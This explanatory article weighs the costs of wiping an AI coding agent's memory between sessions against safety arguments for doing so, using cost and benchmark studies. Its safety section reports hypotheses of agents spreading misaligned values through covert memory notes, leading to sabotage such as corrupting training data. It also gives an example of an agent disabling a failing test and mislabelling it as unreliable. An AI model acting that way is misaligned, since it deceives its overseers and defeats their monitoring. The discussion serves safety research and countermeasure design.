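# What it costs to discard an AI agent's context between sessions

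## What does it mean to discard an agent's context, and why do it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. Discarding its context means starting a new run without what the agent read, tried and concluded in the previous one. AI safety researchers have proposed designing agents this way so that goals and habits built up during earlier work disappear with the record of that work. Useful knowledge is lost too, and recovering it takes extra work.

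Suppose a small company puts an agent in charge of a code repository for a month. The agent fixes reported bugs, updates libraries and reviews the programmers' changes. On day two, it works out that the tests fail unless a local database is running. On day nine, a programmer tells it to stop renaming variables in old files. Whether the agent still has access to this information on day twenty depends almost entirely on the software around the model.

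### Where an agent's memory is

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. For the model to use any information that isn't in the weights, that information has to be in the context window, the text the model can read at one time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that text includes the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened, its own responses and some material that never appears on the user's screen.

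Software called the harness connects the model to the outside world. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, any project instructions, the current folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. If the user replies, the harness sends everything again with the reply added.

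OpenAI's servers let a client refer back to an earlier response instead of resending it. Codex does not use this option, mainly so that each request stands alone and so that OpenAI can serve customers who want none of their data retained. The model therefore seems to remember the conversation because it rereads it at every step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million. Bolin confirms that the volume sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, and explains that caching keeps the amount of computation closer to linear, because the server reuses earlier work whenever the start of a new prompt exactly matches the start of an old one.

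A session is one continuous run of an agent on a shared conversation history. When the history is about to exceed the context window, the harness can replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and continue the session, which engineers call compaction. A context reset instead ends the session and starts a new one with an empty history. A reset does not change the model's weights, so any disposition instilled by training is still present at the start of every session.

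*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes three easily confused properties: long context, long horizon and long-term memory. Long context refers to how much text a model can attend to at once, and long horizon to how many steps a task takes. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and refers to whether information from one step or session is available at a later one. An agent whose model has a very large context window still has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. A small window can be enough for a month's work if the harness keeps condensing what has happened so far.

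### From nothing kept to everything kept

By default, an AI agent forgets between sessions. Developers can give it varying amounts of persistent memory, which is information the agent writes during one session and reads in later ones.

In the most extreme design, the harness keeps nothing from one session to the next. Each bug report opens a new session, in which the agent reads the code it needs and makes its change. On day twenty it runs the tests, sees them fail and works out the database problem again. But the repository outlives the session, so in the third week the agent can still read the code, comments and change descriptions it wrote in the first. For this reason, Alex Mallen counts shared codebases and Slack workspaces as an implicit form of long-term memory in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

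An agent that starts a session without its earlier context can still get project instructions from a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the beginning of the session. Anthropic advises users to put there what they would otherwise re-explain, and to add an entry when they notice themselves repeating a correction from the last session. It also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because longer files take up more context and the model follows them less reliably. When people write the file themselves, the agent's conclusions reach later sessions only if a person chooses to pass them on. But the agent can also write the file. Claude Code has a command that drafts it from the codebase, and a user can tell the agent to add to it.

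The next step towards memory is a reset with a handoff, in which one session leaves a written summary or set of files for the next. At the end of each day the repository agent might record which bugs it fixed, which it abandoned and why, and that the tests need the database. The new session starts with an empty history and this note. It matters what the note leaves out and whether a person can read it. Compaction is similar to a handoff, and Codex's first form of it produced an ordinary text summary. Bolin describes the current form as returning a list that includes an encrypted item, which preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but which the user cannot read.

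Other designs keep memory between sessions but let entries expire. Copilot Memory, a feature of GitHub's coding assistant, saves facts about a repository with citations to the supporting code, and checks those citations against the current code before using a fact. According to GitHub's documentation, the system deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses an entry. Over a one-month job, this would delete very little. The note about the database, which the agent needs every few days, would last the whole job. A scheduled wipe deletes more, because it removes useful entries along with unused ones.

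With full persistent memory, such as Claude Code's "auto memory", notes stay until somebody removes them. The agent saves notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections it has received, ongoing work and decisions that the code does not reveal, and where to find outside information such as an issue tracker. It skips what it could derive from the codebase, so in the example it should be more likely to save the programmer's complaint about renamed variables than the folder layout. At the start of each conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The index and notes are plain text that the user can edit or delete.

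Below, "ephemeral-context design" means any deployment in which little or nothing an agent learns in one session reaches the next. This includes designs that keep nothing, those with only a human-written context file, and those that hand off very little between sessions. Increasingly, someone has to change a setting to get such a deployment. Anthropic has auto memory on by default in sessions on a user's own machine. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the same default for individual subscribers and promised that they would spend less time re-explaining context.

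Chen and colleagues observe that, within a single context window, a model uses the text less well as it grows. Summarizing work that outgrows the window loses information, and memory kept across tasks goes stale or interferes with the current task. These are engineering reasons to discard some context, and they are separate from the safety case for doing so.

### The safety argument

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent's alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended, can change without anyone retraining it. An agent has little reason to store a conclusion that would never affect what it does. Most stored conclusions, such as which folder reports belong in, help it pursue the goals it already had, but a few change what those goals mean. Herd imagines an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest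 towards people, which concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems and saves that belief. Its values then apply to a different set of beings, although its weights and instructions haven't changed.

A more ordinary version could happen in the repository. The company tells the agent to keep the program working for its users. In one session the agent decides that automated scripts which call the program count as users, and it writes this down. From then on it refuses to remove obsolete features. The note looks like any other project fact. Herd sees this as the difficulty with prevention, since learning that shifts an agent's goals is hard to separate from learning that makes it good at the job. A reset removes both, so there is no need to separate them.

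Herd acknowledged that he had little evidence that this was already happening. He pointed to chats, most of them reportedly with ChatGPT, in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and he repeated speculation that ChatGPT's memory feature played a part. He called such signals noisy and had not tried to reproduce them. He also mentioned reports of models drifting into radical statements during long conversations with one another, with no long-term memory involved. If those reports are right, wiping long-term memory between sessions is not enough, because the length of each session matters too. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but tools that write their own notes have since become ordinary products.

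*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) says that, until recently, whatever a model concluded by reflecting on its goals vanished at the end of the chat, but an agent with memory can keep the conclusion and, if the memory is shared, pass it to other copies. The post considers the danger much greater when the updates are unlimited and unreadable, as they may be when learning changes the weights, than when they are stored in a text file that developers can read and remove. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025) hypothesizes more generally that a system that starts out aligned will usually drift out of alignment after enough successive modifications, and uses an agent with long-term memory as an example.

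In the Redwood Research post, Mallen argues that a rare disposition could spread among copies of one model through the notes they leave in memory. He calls this "memetic spread" because the disposition, like a meme, multiplies by being copied. In his example, a model in some contexts objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing of consequence about this, but occasionally it writes a note, in a memory store that people cannot read, that inclines later copies towards the same concern. Those copies add their own notes, and over a long deployment the concern could grow strong enough to motivate covert action against the developer, such as corrupting the training data of future models.

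Harmful dispositions in particular could multiply because, according to Mallen, a copy whose values include a wish for long-term influence has a motive to pass those values on. He considers many such values dangerous. Testing before release may miss these dispositions because they are rare or absent at that point. Developers could test with an artificial memory store of the right size, but they could not easily reproduce the months of writing, reading and selection that shaped the real one.

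Mallen described the risk as "currently speculative". He knew of no clear example and could not say what medium the values would spread through. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post doubted the mechanism, arguing that competition among text notes is weaker and more benign than the pressure of training. If training has not produced a power-seeking model, the commenter argued, a month of note-taking is very unlikely to, and with the weights fixed it should be hard to find any text that turns a current model into a schemer (a system that covertly pursues its own goals). The commenter expected sloppy work and cheating on tasks to spread in the near term instead. Mallen replied that work persists in deployment, so a copy that will work on the same project again next week has a natural reason to think about its future influence, while a copy in an isolated training exercise has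 almost none. The commenter accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment but still did not expect text notes to produce scheming.

The commenter's forecast seems more relevant to an agent like the one in the repository. One session, short of time, might disable a failing test and leave a note that the test is unreliable, and twenty later sessions might then skip it. This could happen without any hidden ambition in the agent. A reset that deleted the note would stop later sessions from skipping the test, unless the first session had also written the same remark into the code. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* reports preliminary results consistent with this forecast, finding that leading models can sometimes continue misaligned actions that they find already under way.

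By 2026 Mallen had grown more worried. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls this kind of spread the most plausible near-term route to a model that is consistently hostile to its developers' aims, though "still quite unlikely right now". His main example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which repeatedly called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, where it could read its own posts. Mallen found that only Anthropic had explicitly discussed this risk for a particular model; the reports he checked from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta did not. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, considers the risk low partly because there are limits on what can pass unnoticed between copies of the model, or through compaction within one long session. These limits come mostly from monitoring. Automated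 systems and employees watch the text channels through which copies communicate, so someone would probably notice a harmful idea that reached hundreds of copies over a few days.

### Statelessness among the countermeasures

Redwood Research's 2025 post lists five countermeasures aimed at memetic spread:

- using the AI itself, which was mostly well behaved at the outset, to construct test memories or to look for signs of spread in real ones
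- repeating alignment audits throughout the deployment
- making the system "more stateless", by splitting memory into several independent stores, running some copies without memory, deleting memory periodically or limiting context
- monitoring the agent with a copy of the same model that has no access to its memories
- keeping stored memories in a form that people can read

Mallen thinks that the AI's own help, repeated audits and the memoryless monitor may remove much of the risk with little loss of capabilities, if developers implement them well. He does not say the same of readable memory, which he warns may be uncompetitive, or of statelessness. He does not estimate what developers would lose by making AIs stateless, but he expects them to build long-term memory because it is useful.

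The cost takes four forms. The most direct is the re-onboarding cost, which is the tokens, time and human effort spent when a fresh session has to reread files, repeat experiments and have things explained again. Herd gives this as a reason to expect future agents to have memory, since nobody wants an agent to repeat the same discovery every time, or to risk that it fails to make it again.

An agent that spends the extra tokens may still do worse at its tasks. Herd compares a model without memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the common errors and odd cases that even data entry involves. To measure the loss, researchers compare the agent's results on the same tasks with and without information retrieved from earlier sessions. The run without it is called the no-memory baseline. The agent sometimes does better without memory,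 because a shorter, cleaner context can help the model more than old notes would.

Third, discarding context makes more work for users and lowers their satisfaction. According to GitHub, users of a stateless assistant must either explain the project's conventions repeatedly or maintain detailed instruction files by hand. In the repository example, a programmer who spends an afternoon on a good context file saves the agent tokens every day afterwards, so a low token bill can leave out a lot of human work.

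The last cost is lost revenue for the company that sells the agent. Herd expects agents that learn on the job to have a large economic advantage over those that cannot. If he is right, a developer that discards its agent's context between sessions will lose customers to one that does not, even if its own agent is safer.

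## What does a coding agent have to relearn when it starts from nothing?

A coding agent that starts with an empty history can still program, but it spends the start of the session finding out where things are in the project and how to run them. Often an earlier session had already found this out.

### The first minutes of a session

The agent typically lists the folders, searches the code for words from the bug report, opens the files that match and then opens the files those depend on. Eventually it has to run the tests, and for that it needs the project's test command. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a session from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, used ten calls to find and edit the faulty code and reproduce the bug. It then tried pytest, a common Python test tool, and got an error because pytest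 was not installed. A second command printed warnings and ran no tests. The third, SymPy's own test function, worked, and the whole session took 15 turns. In a parallel run, the agent had a one-line note about that function, called it straight away and finished in 11 turns. In a series of 60 SymPy tasks with a different model, all 57 runs that tried pytest got the same error.

A coding agent can find the right file quickly and still take much longer to explore related files before editing. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) follows Claude Code through a bug in Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The agent identified the correct file on its second call to the model. It then made 27 more calls to explore related tests and their supporting files before its first edit, and another 21 to check the result. An agent that had worked on Ansible the day before might have skipped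 some of those 27 calls, but it would still have needed to look at the tests for this bug.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides sessions on 500 bug reports into phases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, setup took 10% of the rounds, exploring the code took 30%, and fixing, testing and finishing up took the rest. Most relearning presumably happens during setup and exploration, but those phases also include work that no memory could replace, such as planning the fix and reproducing the bug.

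### Knowledge that is not in the repository

With some work, a fresh session can recover the folder layout, the test command and the current behaviour of the code, but not the reasons behind them if nobody wrote those down. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and reported that design reasons, old constraints and project conventions often exist only in developers' heads. One interviewee said he would ask the developer why a piece of code was written that way, "but the model has no way to ask".

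Even an agent with perfect memory would have that problem, because nobody told it the information, but a context reset erases what people did tell it. In the example of the company's repository, the programmer asked the agent on day nine to stop renaming variables, and that request exists only in that day's conversation. On day twenty the agent may well rename variables again. Rereading uses tokens, but here the programmer has to notice the mistake and repeat the correction.

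Such corrections are also hard to pass on word for word. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real sessions in AI-assisted code editors, found that developers mostly revised partly finished work and kept their corrections short by relying on the accumulated conversation. A new session could not act on one such correction, "Nope, still gray", without that conversation. *Codified Context* (2026) gives developers the rule "If you explained it twice, write it down". Following it can at best spare them a third explanation.

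Failed attempts disappear too, because an agent that tries a fix and removes it usually leaves no trace of it in the files. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), which describes a memory system for coding agents, calls repeating a failed fix a particularly costly form of relearning. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured a similar kind of relearning by interrupting agents partway through a task and giving the half-finished code to a successor. Successors that also received notes or a full record of the earlier work took 20–59% fewer steps, counting both actions and the results they read, than those with the code alone. They also used 42–63% fewer prompt tokens, the units of text that models read and providers bill for. Half-finished code is harder to take over than finished code, so these figures probably overstate what an agent loses between completed tasks.

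### How much of the reading is relearning?

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They report in *SWE-Pruner* that the agent used 76.1% of its tokens to read and search files, 12.1% to run programs and 11.8% to edit.

Every one of those sessions started with no memory of earlier ones, so the 76.1% includes any rereading that memory could have prevented. The figure is only a loose upper limit on that rereading, because some of it is needed anyway. To change a function, the model must have the function's exact current text in its context window, along with the code that calls it, so even an agent with a month's experience of the project would open those files. The figure also leaves out some relearning, since searching for a test command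 counts as running programs.

Some of what a coding agent reads is unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues added a small model that removed irrelevant lines before the agent saw them, token use fell by 23% and the agent solved slightly more tasks. The filter carried nothing over from earlier tasks, so a design that discards context could use it too.

Li, Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring repetition directly. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 60 tasks, ten from each of six repositories, and took each repository's tasks in chronological order. They checked whether each call the agent made matched one it had made in an earlier task. Two commands matched if their first six words were the same, ignoring capitalization and any initial change of folder. Two file operations matched if they used the same tool on files with the same name.

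In the second and third tasks in a repository, 14% of the agent's calls matched an earlier one. After at least five earlier tasks, 30% did. Only 7% matched a call in the complete history of a different repository, and those were mostly generic setup and test commands. Most of the repetition is therefore specific to the project, and it increases as the project's history grows.

The paper treats these measurements as an upper bound on what could be saved. If two bugs are in the same file, the agent has to open it both times, and the second opening counts as a repeat. The method can also miss repetition, such as when the agent searches for the same fact in different words. It counts calls rather than tokens, so repeating a short command counts as much as rereading a long file.

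### What happens to the bill when knowledge is reused?

Li, Xu and colleagues built on these findings with TokenEconomizer, a program outside the agent that learns from finished tasks. It writes one-line facts about a repository, such as which test command works, and puts them in the prompt for later tasks. A model proposes new facts every five tasks. The program adds a fact to the prompt only after three tasks that edited different files have confirmed it, and normally only if the agent has needed it often enough. It drops the fact if later evidence contradicts it.

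The checks can fail. In one series of SymPy tasks, the program recorded pytest as the standard test command because it had counted the agent's failed attempts to run pytest as confirmations. The agent received this false advice in its next task, and the program withdrew the advice after it caused an error.

TokenEconomizer saves money in two other ways. It removes descriptions of tools that the agent doesn't use. The harness sent 23 tool descriptions on every turn, although no repository needed more than seven. It also intervenes when the agent seems stuck in a loop, since failed runs made up 17% of the profiled tasks but 32% of the spending.

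The main test covered 277 tasks in six repositories, with five combinations of agent and model. The average cost per task fell by 18.4–30.9%, including the cost of running TokenEconomizer. The success rate rose in four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the other. The paper also tests each of the three methods alone, in two of the combinations:

| Method used alone | Change in cost, Sonnet 5 | Change in cost, Opus 4.8 |
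|---|---:|---:|
| Reusing facts about the repository | −11.8% | −14.3% |
| Removing unused tools | −13.2% | −17.7% |
| Stopping unproductive loops | −7.1% | −5.4% |
| All three together | −23.6% | −30.9% |

The first row is the best available estimate of what relearning costs, about half of the headline saving. Much of the other half does not depend on knowing the project. In two security benchmarks, where every task came from a different repository, the researchers switched off the reusable facts, and the other two methods still cut costs by 6.4–19.6%. A company that discards its agent's context could get part of that saving by shortening the tool list by hand once.

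The 12–14% figure could be too low for everyday work. Each task started from a fresh copy of the project without the agent's earlier edits, and each series covered 1.9 to 8.5 years of a project's history, long enough for test commands and folder layouts to change. Li, Xu and colleagues expect more reuse when an agent returns to the same code every day.

Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested that situation more directly in *CoReMem*. They used ChainSWE, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a series of bugs in one repository, starting each task with the code the last one left. Each task was a separate session, and besides the code, only a memory written at the end of the previous session could carry over.

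To find out what was worth keeping, the researchers gave the next session the full record of the last one, then removed one kind of content at a time. Removing either the earlier commands or the repository content the agent had read made the next session take more steps. Removing the agent's written reasoning added no steps and saved tokens. The researchers therefore built a short memory around file locations and test commands. On tasks that touched previously changed files, this memory saved as many steps as the full record with 6% of the text, although the median saving was only two steps.

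With this memory, an unmodified 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took 10% fewer steps than without it and used the same number of tokens. Across six unmodified models, steps fell by 3–13%, while token use ranged from 7% lower to 14% higher. After the researchers trained the Qwen model to use the memory efficiently, it solved more tasks than the unmodified model without memory, with 17% fewer steps and 11% fewer tokens. Some of that gain came from the training alone. On SWE-bench Verified, where there were no earlier tasks to remember, the trained model took 7% fewer steps and used 9% fewer tokens than the unmodified one.

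With the same Qwen model, three older memory systems raised total token use by 57–113%, because writing and retrieving the memories used more tokens than they saved. The savings also depend on the harness. When Li, Verma and colleagues moved the untrained Qwen model and their memory to OpenHands, another open-source agent, the average session grew from 33.8 to 38.6 steps and used 38% more tokens, although the agent solved more tasks. On SWEContextBench, a different set of paired tasks, the memory cut both steps and tokens by at least a quarter. These results show that remembering earlier work can reduce an agent's token use, but not that every fresh start wastes a large number of tokens.

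### How caching changes the price

Caching lowers the bill as well as the amount of computation, because providers charge less for text the server has already processed. Bai and colleagues describe separate Claude Sonnet 4.5 prices for new input, output, cache writes and cache reads. Cache reads are the cheapest per token and output is the most expensive, but there were so many cache reads that they made up the largest part of the bill in every phase of the work. Sepidband and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On a harder benchmark, it used an average of 3.7 million tokens per bug, 98% of which were cache reads.

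Suppose an agent opens a 2,000-token file at the start of a session and then makes 50 more calls to the model. The harness resends the file's text with each call, which adds 100,000 tokens to the total. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, those repeats cost five times as much as the first reading. Relearning something at the start of a session therefore costs more than relearning it near the end.

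The same arithmetic applies to memory, since remembered text also adds to the cost of every step. Notes save money only if they are shorter than the material they replace or make some steps unnecessary. In the CoReMem experiments, giving Claude Opus 5.5 the full history of earlier tasks reduced its steps by 17% but raised token use by 25%, and the cost per session hardly changed. If a session is left open overnight, the server still has to process the entire conversation again in the morning, because a cache like the one Bai and colleagues used in their cost calculations lasts only five minutes.

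Caching also makes published token counts hard to compare. For one set of runs, Li, Verma and colleagues report about 25,000 tokens per task with an allowance for caching and 383,000 without it. *PROJECTMEM* estimates that rereading a project takes "thousands of tokens per session", but doesn't measure it. A few thousand tokens read once can easily count as more than 100,000 by the end of a session.

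### A week of relearning

Suppose a team runs 50 sessions a week, fixes one bug in each, and carries nothing over between them. If each session uses 911,000 tokens and costs $0.504, as Wang and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without their filter, the weekly total is about 45.6 million tokens and $25.20. We also assume that relearning accounts for 11.8–14.3% of this total, as the ablation of TokenEconomizer suggests. Those percentages refer to cost, but we apply them to tokens too. The table adds two deliberately high figures for comparison.

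| Share of the total treated as relearning | Tokens per week | Cost per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| 11.8%, saved by reusing facts with Sonnet 5 | 5.4 million | $2.97 |
| 14.3%, saved by reusing facts with Opus 4.8 | 6.5 million | $3.60 |
| 30%, as if every repeated call were avoidable | 13.7 million | $7.56 |
| 76.1%, as if all reading were relearning | 34.7 million | $19.18 |

Relearning most likely costs the whole team three or four dollars a week. The CoReMem experiments provide a separate check, with a similar result. In them, memory reduced the cost of a session with Claude Opus 5.5 from $0.237 to $0.205, saving $1.61 over 50 sessions, though the researchers ran each task only once with that model. Real sessions may be much longer than these bug fixes. If each session cost ten times as much, relearning would cost $30–36 a week. The team might still not notice, because Bai and colleagues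 found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

People's time could easily cost more than the tokens. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, one minute of explanation at the start of each session would add up to 50 minutes a week, or $50. That is roughly 15 times the estimated token cost of three or four dollars.

It is unclear whether one minute is realistic, because measurements of how long people spend re-explaining a project are hard to find. Lyu and colleagues collected builders' experiences and opinions rather than timings. *Programming by Chat* sorts messages by purpose, and it shows developers preparing for the next session. Some asked the AI to write documents that later sessions could read, and one told it to "create a prompt for the next chat" covering all the remaining steps. Such requests replace some of the developer's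 explaining with tokens for the agent to process, but the developer still has to think to ask before the session ends.

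## Do written project instructions make up for the lost context?

A context file written by a person is the easiest way to prepare an agent for its next session, because the agent doesn't have to accumulate anything. If such files restored most of what a reset removes, little would be lost by discarding context except the time spent writing them.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,300 context files. About 70% of the files contained implementation details, 68% described the architecture and 62% listed commands for building and running the program. A new session can find much of this in the repository, so the file mainly saves it from having to search.

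### Success rates and cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues from popular Python projects. Those projects had no context files, so the researchers had each agent generate them with the command recommended for that agent. The second was CTXBench, a new benchmark of 138 issues from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written their own context files. The table shows how often the agents solved the CTXBench tasks.

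| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2 points. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered it by 0.5 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench. Developers' files raised it by about 19%, averaged across the four models.

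The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With a context file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Removing the testing advice from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 16–21% without significantly changing its success rate.

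Many of the context files included an overview of the codebase, but these overviews did not help the agents reach a relevant file in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated existing documentation. To check, they deleted the documentation from the repositories and retested three of the agents. The generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average. A context file may be more useful in a project with very little documentation.

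A 20% increase would add about $5 to the $25.20 that the team in the earlier example spends on its 50 weekly sessions. Relearning probably costs that team three or four dollars, so a general context file could cost more in tokens than the relearning it is meant to prevent. TokenEconomizer's short, confirmed facts, however, lowered costs.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that context files made an agent faster. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small code changes from ten repositories, once with and once without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%. Median input tokens rose by 3%, but not significantly.

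Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the changes were correct. They inspected 50 outputs to check that the agent had made a real attempt, which would not reveal a subtle bug or a skipped check. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Gloaguen and colleagues on success, but the two studies disagree about effort. Codex with GPT-5.2 took more steps on CTXBench when it had the developers' file, and its average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54.

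The choice of tasks may explain part of this. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, in repositories whose context files covered conventions, architecture and a project description. The average CTXBench change was 119 lines. Knowing the layout in advance might save a large share of the work on a small change, but on a larger one, following the file's advice to test thoroughly might add more work than knowing the layout saves. Neither study tested this explanation.

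### Missing skill and missing knowledge

A context file can help when an agent fails because it lacks a fact about the project. It does little when the agent has the facts but lacks the skill to implement the change well.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, concludes that the agents' lack of skill is the main reason context files don't improve success. The experiment tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. The agents received no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages they could open when needed. Claude attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each condition, for 288 evaluated runs.

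| Context supplied | Claude Code pass rate | Codex pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. In two of the repositories, the topic pages had roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as the context file, and the extra text did not raise the pass rate either.

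Khatri then examined four tasks in which the agent had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built a complete compiler optimization but introduced a bug. In another, it found the relevant rule in the code but applied the check incorrectly. Khatri reran two of the four tasks under all three conditions, with both agents. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude failed every run of one task. On the other, it passed two of three runs without context, one of three with the whole file, and none with the topic pages. Three runs per condition are too few to show that context did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

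The line between skill and knowledge is not always as clear as Khatri suggests. One task required a program to refresh its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri calls this a poor choice of design pattern. But if a maintainer had asked for early refreshing in a previous session, an agent that remembered the request might have passed. The analysis shows that nothing in these context files would have helped the agent pass, but it doesn't rule out that other project knowledge would have.

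The experiment could also have missed a sizeable benefit. By Khatri's own calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, and reliably detecting one of 10 points would take about 120–200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks more times would help little, because most of the variation is between tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also reports a null result, with a pass rate of 50.2% without coding rules and 49.8% with a publicly available set.

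Claude did seem to work differently when the context file for opshin, a compiler, warned it that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per session, compared with 2.44 times with the whole file in the prompt and 1.67 times with the topic page. Its running time was about 24% lower in both conditions that included the warning. Khatri calls the finding exploratory because it rests on five tasks and emerged from a later analysis. Codex showed no such saving, and in another repository Claude was slower with context. The mechanism is still plausible, because without the file each new session could learn how slow the tests were only by running them.

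A weaker agent may gain more from project knowledge. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, used a small Qwen model with a context window of only 16,000 tokens. It solved 25.5% of SWE-bench Verified without guidance, 28.3% with a generated description of the repository and 33.0% with a refined version of that description. They refined it by having the model invent practice bugs, try to fix them and revise the guidance where the attempts fell short.

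The refined guidance helped the agent find the right file and raised the share of tasks on which it produced a testable patch by 14.5 percentage points. About 59% of the testable patches were correct with or without guidance, so the guidance gave the agent missing knowledge but did not improve its skill. An agent with a large context window has more room to explore until it finds the file unaided, which may be why the overviews in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments helped so little.

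### What passing tests leaves out

None of the agents in these experiments had an earlier session to forget, whether or not they had a file, so the results don't show that an agent loses little by forgetting. The experiments measured the value of particular texts, and a general project file may not mention last week's failed fix or a programmer's complaint about renamed variables. Where the researchers scored success, they used tests, and a change can pass tests while breaking the project's conventions.

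*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured conventions separately. Its system, RepoNorm, searches a repository's documentation, settings and code for norms, meaning requirements and conventions for how people should make changes. It checks each norm against the evidence and writes the accepted ones into pages an agent can consult. The researchers tested three models on 121 tasks from six Python repositories, with and without these pages.

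"Contribution norms" in the table cover work that accompanies a change, such as writing tests, updating documentation and following the project's style. The last column shows how often an agent passed the functional tests and met every norm the researchers checked.

| Model | Contribution norms met, without → with RepoNorm | Functional tests passed | Tests passed and all norms met |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
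| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 59.5% → 68.6% | 3.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 2.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

Compliance with contribution norms clearly improved for all three models. Compliance with norms about how the program behaves hardly changed, and the agents already met 88–96% of those without help. The gains in functional success were not statistically significant. In total, the agents used 34% more tokens and 25% more time with the norm pages, and RepoNorm took an average of nine minutes to prepare each set.

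An agent can pass every functional test and still miss a project convention. In one task, Qwen added a feature to Jinja, a Python library for web templates, wrote tests for it and passed all 171 functional checks, but didn't update the changelog. The contribution guide in the repository requires a changelog entry with every code change. An agent that remembered being corrected on this the week before would have had a better chance of complying.

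He and colleagues probably understate what complete guidance could achieve, because RepoNorm's pages fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms used for scoring and partly covered another 28. Their system also looks only for norms with some evidence in the repository, so it would miss a preference mentioned only in a chat.

Rejected designs are even harder to recover from the current code. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a Python web framework, that produced duplicate database results. Developers accepted a fix that used the function distinct(), then withdrew it because it failed with one type of database. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years until they adopted another approach. When the researchers gave the same bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it chose distinct() again and passed every test in the benchmark.

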